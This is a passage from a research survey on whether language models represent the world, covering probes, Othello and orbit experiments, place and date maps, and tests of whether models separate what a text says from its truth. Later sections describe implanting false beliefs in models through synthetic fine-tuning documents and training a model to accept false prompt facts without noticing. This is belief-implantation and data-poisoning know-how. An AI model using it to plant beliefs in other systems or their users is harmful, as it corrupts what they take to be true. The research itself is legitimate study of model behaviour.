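Suppose a model has learned to predict the daily reports in the town with many rain reporters, and a researcher wants to know whether its activations contain the weather. The researcher runs several thousand transcripts through the model, saves the activations at the end of each one, and looks up whether it rained that day. A probe is a much simpler model that learns to predict the weather from those activations. The most common kind is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

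prediction = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Training picks weights that work well for some of the transcripts, and the researcher tests the probe on the others.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the weather, but not that the model uses it, as Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. A household's electricity meter carries information about when the family is on holiday, but the power company may use the readings only to calculate the bill. The probe may also infer the weather itself. If the activations store only the words of a transcript, a powerful enough probe could learn to count the reports of rain. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and trying the same probe on an untrained network.

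To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change its activations. They can add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations, which raises the probe's prediction, and then let the model continue its computation. If the model uses this information to predict reports, it should now assign a higher probability to "rain".

| Design | What researchers do | What success can show |
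|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple model to predict a fact from the activations | The activations carry information about the fact |
| Intervention | Change the activations and compare the outputs | The model uses the information to produce that output |
| Retraining | Give the model a few examples of a new task | The model relies on the information when it learns something new |
| Alignment | Look for a simple mapping between the vectors of two systems | The two systems organise things in a similar way |

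None of these designs shows by itself what function a state has. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state's function depends on why training preserved it. Williams counts a match with the world only if it helps to explain the model's success. Intervening in the town where reporters copy an official bulletin would give the same result as intervening in the town where they look out of the window. Researchers therefore have to combine these experiments with what they know about the training.

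### A board that nobody showed the model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. Each game was a list of up to 60 squares, such as C5 or E3. The data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

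After training, the model's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a model on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it could not simply have memorised games.

They trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's activations. The best nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while probes of an untrained network misclassified about a quarter. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared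 in the training data.

Linear probes did badly in this study, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model tracks which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, not which are black. To turn "mine" into "black", a probe has to combine it with whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot do that. When they used a linear probe to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, it got 99.6% of them right, and adding a single vector to each layer was enough to flip a disc. The model's categories were slightly alien, in Cappelen and Dever's sense, but easy to translate.

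Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it also has some shortcut. But altering the model's internal board still changed its moves late in the game.

The board states are good candidates for representations on both accounts. As Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest for board games, training could have preserved these states because they track the board, and the interventions show that the model's success depends on their matching it. But the board is not outside the text in the way that the weather is. A program generated the games without a physical board. The list of moves fixes the position, so any fact about the board is also a fact about the list. The list also can't be wrong about the board in the way that a weather report can be wrong about the weather.

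### Changing what a program does

The text of a computer program, together with its input, also determines what happens when the program runs. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), researchers trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. They used a probe on the model's activations to read the robot's state after each command, although the training data never showed these intermediate states.

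The activations might have contained only a record of the commands, which the probe had learned to carry out. To test this, the researchers kept every program and every activation the same but changed what the commands do, so that "turn left" might now turn the robot right. They ran the programs again under the new rules and trained a new probe to predict the new situations from the old activations. If the activations were only a record of the commands, the new probe should have done as well as the original. It did worse, which suggests that the model had done some of the interpreting under the original rules.

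This experiment closely resembles Putnam's permutation argument, since it changes what the words stand for and leaves the text alone. However, Putnam's reinterpretations keep every sentence true, while these new rules do not fit the training data. Each training program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, which provided evidence for the original rules. The model therefore had more evidence than the one in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which never sees what programs do. The experiment also tests only what information the model carries, and does not show that the model used the robot's situation to choose the next command.

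### Orbits without gravity

An intervention can show what a model uses for the task it already performs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) study what a model relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. They argue that an ordinary probe cannot show this, because many different facts may be readable from the same activations.

For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained models on 100 labelled games at a time. A model that bases its labels on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71.

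Random labels are a harsh test because nothing about the discs helps to predict them. Training on Othello helped a great deal when the new task depended on the discs in a regular way. For instance, the trained transformer could learn to predict whether black or white had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for the untrained one. So the trained model had kept a good deal of usable information about the board.

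The model tended to confuse boards that had the same legal next moves. This fits a teleosemantic account quite well. Training rewarded the model for predicting moves, so the model was less likely to preserve differences between boards that didn't affect the next move. Its internal states may have the function of tracking the board only as far as the moves depend on it.

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals as tokens. A transformer trained on these sequences predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 if predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.) Newton's law says that the gravitational force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

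*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The researchers retrained the model to predict the size of this force. An orbit shows almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so they included two true forces from every solar system in the test. They then had a program search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

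In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The model starts with unrelated random vectors for neighbouring intervals, so it has to learn that they are close together in space. When Liu and colleagues probed the original model's token vectors for position, the R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A model that cannot recover distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

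They trained new models on simpler data that gave positions as ordinary numbers, and added some noise so that the models learned to recover from small errors. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

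Two positions show a planet's speed and direction, so a model mainly has to work out the force. With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The models with the longer record also made better predictions.

The orbit experiments support the conclusion that a good predictor need not have the model a physicist would hope for. They do not support the broader conclusion, sometimes drawn from them, that it need not have a model of the world. The elliptical shape of a planet's path is a fact about the world, as is the force on the planet, and a tide table is about the sea even if its author knows nothing about gravity. Liu and colleagues also did not alter their models' activations, so their probes do not show which quantities the models used.

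### Cities, dates and colours

A model can learn where Lima is only because people wrote about the city, and what they wrote depended partly on where it was. No rule would let the model work out the city's latitude from the letters of its name. Places are therefore a better test than Othello of whether a model trained on text tracks something beyond the text.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Meta's Llama 2 models, which had learned from ordinary text, and trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures and the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books. In the largest model, the R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for historical figures and 0.89 for songs, films and books. It was only 0.36 for places within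 New York City, many of which are obscure.

A model might get a good score without anything like a map. If its activations record only that a place is in Peru, the probe can learn Peru's coordinates from the training examples and assign them to every Peruvian place. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes without any examples from a particular country and tested them on places there. For each place, they measured the share of all places that the probe put closer to the correct spot than it put the place itself. Chance would give 0.5. Leaving out the country raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the country in the right direction from other countries but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map, because a model could also record categories larger than countries. Leaving out a country made the results worse, but leaving out a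 century hardly affected the results for people who had died in it.

They also found single units in the network that responded to dates. To test one, they gave a smaller Llama 2 model a sentence saying that a famous song, film or book was written in "19", leaving the rest of the year blank. Setting the unit's activation to different values changed which decade the model predicted. This is evidence that the model uses date information, but the test covered only three works and one kind of sentence. Rhee regards interpretability results of this general kind as indirect evidence for the derivative form of reference he proposes.

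Colours give a similar result. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the arrangement of colour words in three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) with a standard three-dimensional map of how people perceive colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant. It is less surprising given the studies showing that blind adults also arrange colour words roughly as sighted people do. But the researchers measured only a correspondence, so the study doesn't show whether the models use this arrangement.

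Results from 2026 make a simpler explanation of these maps more plausible, namely that they arise from how often words appear together. Writers mention two places together more often if the places are close, and two dates together more often if they are close in time. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that this pattern alone is enough for simple word vectors to form curved sheets for maps, curved lines for history and circles for recurring times, such as the months of the year. The proof doesn't cover larger models, but they show the same shapes. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) presents a probe for finding such curved shapes and uses it to recover them for places and dates in Llama 2.

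*World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduces much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result, on their own data, using static word vectors. A word's static vector is the same in every sentence and is based on the words that usually appear near it. Language models did better, but mostly at putting a place in the right country or a person in the right century. Their advantage was much smaller in arranging places within a country or people within a century, where a real map or timeline should help most. Some of their advantage also came from identifying which person or place a name referred to. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which give two people with the same name different vectors, matched one language model on places and another on years of death.

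These findings weaken the argument that a readable map must be a sophisticated model of the world, but they do not show that the map is only about words. People mention nearby cities together because they travel, trade and share news between them, so distances on the ground help cause the pattern in the text. The activations carry information about both the distances and the pattern, and finding a readable map does not settle which explains the model's success. Towns on opposite sides of a closed border might provide a test, since they are close together but people may rarely mention them together. If a model placed them close together and used that to answer questions about distance, simple co-occurrence would be a poor explanation.

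### Matching systems that learned separately

If the world helps to shape a model's activations, systems that learn from different data might end up with similar arrangements of activations. Søgaard based his reply to Bender and Koller on this idea. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) collect evidence for it from text, images, sound and recordings of brain activity.

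Language models can summarise words or passages as vectors called embeddings, but two models give the same passage quite different vectors. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues developed a program that translates one model's vectors into another's. It learns to do this without pairs of vectors for the same passage, the passages themselves or access to the model that produced the first set. The program maps the vectors into a shared space and from there into the second model's space, where it learns to make the translations resemble that model's own vectors. On a measure where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, the translated vectors scored up to about 0.92 against the correct ones. They also kept enough information for the researchers to reconstruct parts of the original text.

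Since both models had learned from text, this shows that they organise text in a similar way, but not that the organisation matches anything else. Comparisons between text and other kinds of data are more relevant, and their results are weaker:

- **Words and pictures.** One group matched the categories of a vision model with those of a language model without any labelled pairs, and classified pictures into ten categories with 51% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.
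- **Early word learning.** A simulated learner had to decide which of two new words went with which of two new pictures, using only how each resembled things it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time when it knew 21 concepts and about 90% when it knew 83.
- **Brain activity.** Researchers compared how similar pairs of words were in a language model with how similar the brain's electrical responses to them were. The correlation was positive but tiny, at about 0.09.

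Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared structure to human experience. People encounter mountains, trails and tents together, so these also occur together in what people write, photograph and record. Ramidi and Scharp reject the bolder Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models are converging on the structure of reality. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" match each other and pictures of dragons, even though dragons don't exist.

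Ramidi and Scharp also point out that researchers may have built in some of the similarity. Many training methods pull related items together and spread the rest evenly over a sphere, which would make the results look alike whatever the data. Some standard measures can show a match between spaces whose overall shapes differ. The data also all come from people. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, microphones cover the range of human hearing, and photographers usually hold the camera at eye level. Ramidi and Scharp suggest generating text, pictures and sound from a simulated world whose structure researchers know, to check whether separately trained models recover that structure.

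Their most ambitious proposal is that the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way, are enough to ground a language model's words. This would satisfy Coelho Mollo and Millière's condition about information, but it doesn't address whether the model uses the patterns or whether training gave them a function. It also doesn't explain error. Ramidi and Scharp argue that an octopus with a camera could match words to pictures, as Søgaard's radio does, and even produce an image of a coconut without having seen one. But they assume that the octopus already knows what its pictures are of.

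Alignment also matches kinds of things rather than particular events. It could pair "rain" with pictures of rain because both go with umbrellas, puddles and grey skies. Those associations would hold whether or not it was raining in Lima today, so even a perfect match would not show whether a model treats a particular report of rain as something that could be false.

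## Whether language models separate what a text says from the fact that it was written

A language model can receive a report of rain in its training text, where it slightly changes the model's parameters, or in a prompt, which doesn't change them. Either way, the model could treat the report as a claim that may be false, or only as text that makes other text more likely. Researchers have mostly tested this with false or invented statements, because with a true statement they can't tell whether a model is following the statement or the facts.

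### Learning which source to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a small set of texts. Some texts paired a question with its answer, such as "What did xyz do?" with "Queen". Others were definitions that linked an alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, each a string of six random characters. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

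In a second stage, the researchers gave the model definitions of new aliases but no questions about them. When they later asked about these aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small but clear over 20 runs. When the tags were right only 95% of the time, the model relied more on a wrong definition with the reliable tag than on a correct one with the unreliable tag.

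A system can learn to discount a source without taking words to represent anything. The model behaved rather like someone who has learned to trust one newspaper and not another, but the same effect appeared in an image-recognition network that had no sentences to take as true or false. That network learned labels for grids of handwritten digits, with a pattern of pixels as the tag.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a probe to identify which tag had introduced an alias, using the model's activations while it answered questions about that alias. In their standard set-up, the probe could not do this. The model had apparently learned less from one source without recording that the source was doubtful.

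A label can help a model learn even when the label has nothing to do with truth. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) mixed useful biographies with junk biographies, which covered so many people that each appeared 0.2 times or less on average during training. The model learned almost nothing from the junk. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that putting a fixed string in front of the useful documents made the model better at answering questions about them. The string marked the facts that would come up again.

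Web addresses seem to work in a similar way. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) places each document's address at the top, which lets a model learn more from the same amount of text. Tests with scrambled addresses, which give no hint of whether the source is a respected newspaper or a gossip site, suggested that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

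All these results fit the evidential and representational readings equally well. On the evidential reading, a source is like a barometer, which may be more or less accurate. Reliability also matters on the representational reading, because someone who takes sentences as claims needs to know which sources to believe.

### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn something that none of its training documents states. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use that to answer further questions, without seeing the distances again or reasoning step by step in writing. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased, and others trained only on pairs of numbers could define the function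 that connected them.

No author in the training text had written that the unnamed city was Paris, so the model had to work this out by combining the distances given in many separate sentences. The simplest explanation of those sentences is that they describe a city in a particular place, and the model found that explanation.

However, the distances were all correct, so the model could treat every sentence as an accurate measurement and never had to understand a sentence and reject it. The experiment is good evidence that a model can use text to learn about something beyond the text, but it doesn't test whether the model treats text as something that could be wrong.

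### Cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news stories and textbook passages, in which the claim was true. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

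They compared this method with two others. One stated the false fact in the prompt as persuasively as possible. The other edited the parameters that seemed to store the true fact. To find out how deeply each model held the fact, they tested three things:

- **Use.** The model had to write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.
- **Resistance.** The researchers told the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
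- **Internal states.** Probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones classified the implanted fact.

The prompted models and those trained on documents used most of the false facts in new tasks, while the edited models mostly did not. When challenged, the prompted models often stopped asserting the false fact. The models trained on documents usually continued to assert it, unless it was as absurd as the claim about gravity, and some argued for it against their opponent. Extra reasoning made little difference. In tests on another model, Qwen3-32B, chains of reasoning switched sides in at most 10% of cases.

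The probes usually classified the implanted facts as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to look for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. These detected most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones. The difference they detected doesn't prove that the model disbelieved those facts, since it could come from the unusual style of the artificial documents, which used many words that express surprise.

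To estimate a maintenance budget, the model had to work out what else would be true if ovens ran hotter. A list of words that tend to follow "cake" would not have helped much, so the result fits the representational reading better than the evidential one. But the model trained on the false law of gravity was inconsistent. It used the law to solve physics problems, then correctly identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text.

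### Warnings that training ignores

If a model read its training documents as claims, a clear warning should stop it from accepting them. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that the document was written to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false claims. Neither version did much to stop models from accepting those claims, except the most absurd ones. When the researchers showed a model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily spotted the notice and said they were false.

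The same model could therefore recognise a warning in a prompt but fail to apply it in training. A person who reads a story marked as a hoax can remember the story without believing it, whereas the model seems to have retained the content of the text but not the warning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly found no record of the tag when they used a probe to look for it.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the people and institutions mentioned in the documents. Belief was about the same whether the documents mentioned well-known ones, invented ones or none. This seems to conflict with the experiment on tags, but unlike the institutions, the tags had a perfect record within a single set of training texts. Even the tags had only a small effect.

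One kind of warning did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which an instruction stated the false claims, said they were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same kind of instruction was less effective at the top of a document outside a conversation.

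This result fits both readings. A model that kept the content of the false facts separate from its own view of the world would behave this way. So would a model that had learned to produce certain answers after a certain instruction, without taking any of them to be true or false.

### Retracted papers

Scientific retractions are a natural version of the warning, except that the notice often appears separately from the paper. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports finding about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers, nearly one in three, in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models. Journals had withdrawn them for many reasons, including plagiarism, so not all of their findings are false. For about a quarter of the papers found, the notice cited errors or unreliable results.

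In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had received a lot of public attention. Journals had retracted all of them well before the models' training data ended. The models still described between 82% and 88% of the articles as not retracted.

The three models had still learned something about which articles were retracted. All three correctly identified the same 14, when chance would have produced at most about one such agreement. Given the full text of articles still in good standing, they wrongly claimed a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. But when they did identify a retracted article, any detailed reason they gave for the retraction was usually wrong.

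Thelwall's test covers only what models can recall without searching. A model with a search tool can look up an article's status, as the web versions of these systems do. The models' explanations also suggest that some only checked the title and abstract for a notice, so they may have had information about the retractions that they didn't use. A model with no information about a retraction does not necessarily treat the paper's findings as true, and Thelwall did not test whether the models did.

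### Belief and reality in a prompt

When a text is in the prompt, models are better at separating what it says from the fact that it was written. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put a false claim in a special tag at the start of a prompt to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model sometimes went along with the claim, but when it did, it almost always attributed the claim to the prompt.

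Sutradhar and Roger wanted to remove this behavior because safety researchers sometimes need a model to accept a false fact during a test. They fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in the tag, then tested it on facts it had not seen. They counted a response as showing belief only if it used the fact and didn't mention the tag or the prompt.

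| False facts in training | Share of responses showing belief in a new false fact |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

These figures come from simple questions about the facts, and the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The extra training also changed the model's activations. Before it, a method that translates activations into words produced "false", "wrong" and similar terms when the tag held a false fact. Afterwards, it produced no more of them than for a true fact. Small models can therefore treat a statement as something the prompt says without accepting it as true, but a modest amount of training can make them stop. This habit was hardest to remove for events after the model's original training had ended. The model knew nothing about these events, so it kept citing the prompt.

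Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep a belief apart from reality. Their prompts had the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. In a related test that required working out a character's belief from what the character had seen, three models with about 3 billion parameters failed and three with about 7 billion succeeded.

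In one kind of experiment, the researchers copied a small part of the models' activations from a prompt about a red cup into one about a blue cup, and the answer changed from "blue" to "red". The same part controlled the answer about reality, so it stored a colour without marking it as believed or real. A different part, active at the question in the prompt, determined whether the model answered about Anna's belief or about reality. Changing that part switched between the two answers without introducing a new colour.

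This is the best evidence so far that a model can hold a sentence's content fixed while changing whether it counts as true. The result appeared in three model families, and the researchers randomised the order of the sentences so that the models couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. But the prompts came from a few templates, and "In reality the cup is red" is also just a sentence in the prompt, so the models separated one character's view from the narrator's, as a careful reader of fiction does.

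Some kinds of rejection work less reliably. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines cases where a model repeats its original answer even though the prompt now contains a negation. In these failures, the negation changed the model's activations, but too weakly to change the answer. One component's attention to the original answer fell from 38% to 17%, whereas it fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded. When the researchers doubled the changes that the negation caused in certain units, the model repeated its original answer in only 59% of the failed cases.

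### Saying and asserting

A sentence can also appear without anybody asserting it. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. A speaker who is only reading the first half aloud can sensibly add the second, because they aren't asserting that it is raining.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and several versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. A character called Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In one version she is making a sincere statement, and in another a teacher has asked her to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. The models said that Robin made sense more often in the second version, by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and 40 when they did not. The classroom setting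 had much less effect on a similar sentence that Robin was not reading, for which acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.

The models therefore distinguished between producing words and vouching for them. Zheng and colleagues then tested whether this came from reasoning about Robin. They asked each model what Robin would say in 12 situations, and separately which situations she might be in if she said the odd sentence. With reasoning switched on, each model family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations in which, according to its own answers to the first question, she would not say it. Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning on the earlier tests, so they may have recalled what philosophers say about such sentences instead of working it out. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may do better.

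The same distinction arises in conversation when a user holds a mistaken belief. If someone says "I believe that" followed by something false, a model should be able to acknowledge that the person believes it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the final study, which covered 24 models and 13,000 questions.

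The newer models in the study, from GPT-4o onwards, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was attributed to someone else, as in "Mary believes that", the drop was only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models.

The contrast suggests that the newer models could represent a false belief, since they did so when the belief was Mary's. They may have corrected the user instead of acknowledging the user's belief because people often use "I believe" to make a cautious statement, and because developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes. The study appeared in November 2025, and its figures do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

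### One model, many authors

A sceptic can accept all these results and say that a language model treats the writers it learned from as a novelist treats characters, keeping track of what each would say without taking a view of its own. On this view, when a story says that the cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, the model predicts "blue" in sentences about her thoughts and "red" in the narrator's voice. After 40,000 documents about hot ovens, it predicts what a baker in the world they describe would write, including the budget. When it calls a document untrustworthy, it is predicting how a sensible critic would describe it.

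The reply explains especially well the effect of telling a model to pretend, because the instruction introduces a new character and the false facts apply only to that character. It also explains the inconsistent physicist, because someone who solves a problem with the inverse cube law and someone who marks mistakes in a textbook are different authors, and the model may imitate each in turn.

The sceptic's explanation has more trouble with the city that no document named. No author in the training text had worked out that it was Paris, so the model could not simply copy the answer. The sceptic can say that the model predicted what an author who knew the answer would write, but the model had to find the answer to do that. Zheng and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the sceptic's view, since a model that understood texts by simulating their authors should have given matching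 answers about what Robin would say and why she said it. The results are just as hard to reconcile with the view that the models fully grasp assertion.

These experiments cannot settle whether language models separate what a text says from the fact that it was written, because each leaves something out. The distances to the unnamed city were evidence about a place, but no document contradicted them. Slocum and colleagues' documents were false, but apart from the notices, the model received no new evidence against them. Steele and colleagues' prompts described both a belief and the reality, but only in words.

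### A test that would separate the two readings

Researchers could combine these designs by inventing a town and training a model on two kinds of material about it. A large set of distance readings from a simulated world would show that the town is on the south coast, while travel guides by many authors, all copying an old mistake, would place it on the north coast. No document would mention the conflict. The researchers would then have the model continue a guide, plan deliveries to the town and judge what a guide says.

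The simplest version of the sceptic's view is that the model has a separate habit for each kind of text. If so, its answer should depend on what the request sounds like.

| Task | If the model takes the guides to be about the town | If it has a habit for each kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a new guide | North | North |
| Plan a delivery, in a request worded like a set of readings | South | South |
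| Plan a delivery, in a request worded like a guide | South | North |
| Judge a guide's statement that the town is in the north | False, though the model can still say what it means | Depends on the wording |

Only the third and fourth tasks would distinguish between the interpretations, and most existing tests resemble the first two. Researchers should also move the town in the simulation while keeping the guides the same, and then change the guides while keeping the town where it is. If the model takes the guides to be about the town, moving the town should change its deliveries and its verdict on the guides, but not how it continues them. Changing the guides should change how the model continues them, but not its deliveries, as long as the readings are much better evidence than the guides.

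The last step would be to examine the model's internal states. If a single state encodes the town's position, changing it from south to north should redirect the deliveries and make the model judge the guides true, without changing its account of what the guides say. If the researchers instead found separate, unconnected positions for the readings and the guides, the sceptic would have the better explanation.

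No author who knew everything about the town wrote any of the training text. If the model was predicting such an author, as a sceptic could still say, it would have to work out where the town is, compare the guide's sentence with the answer and find the sentence false. That is what the representational reading describes, so the dispute would be about whether to call the result the model's own view or an imaginary author's.
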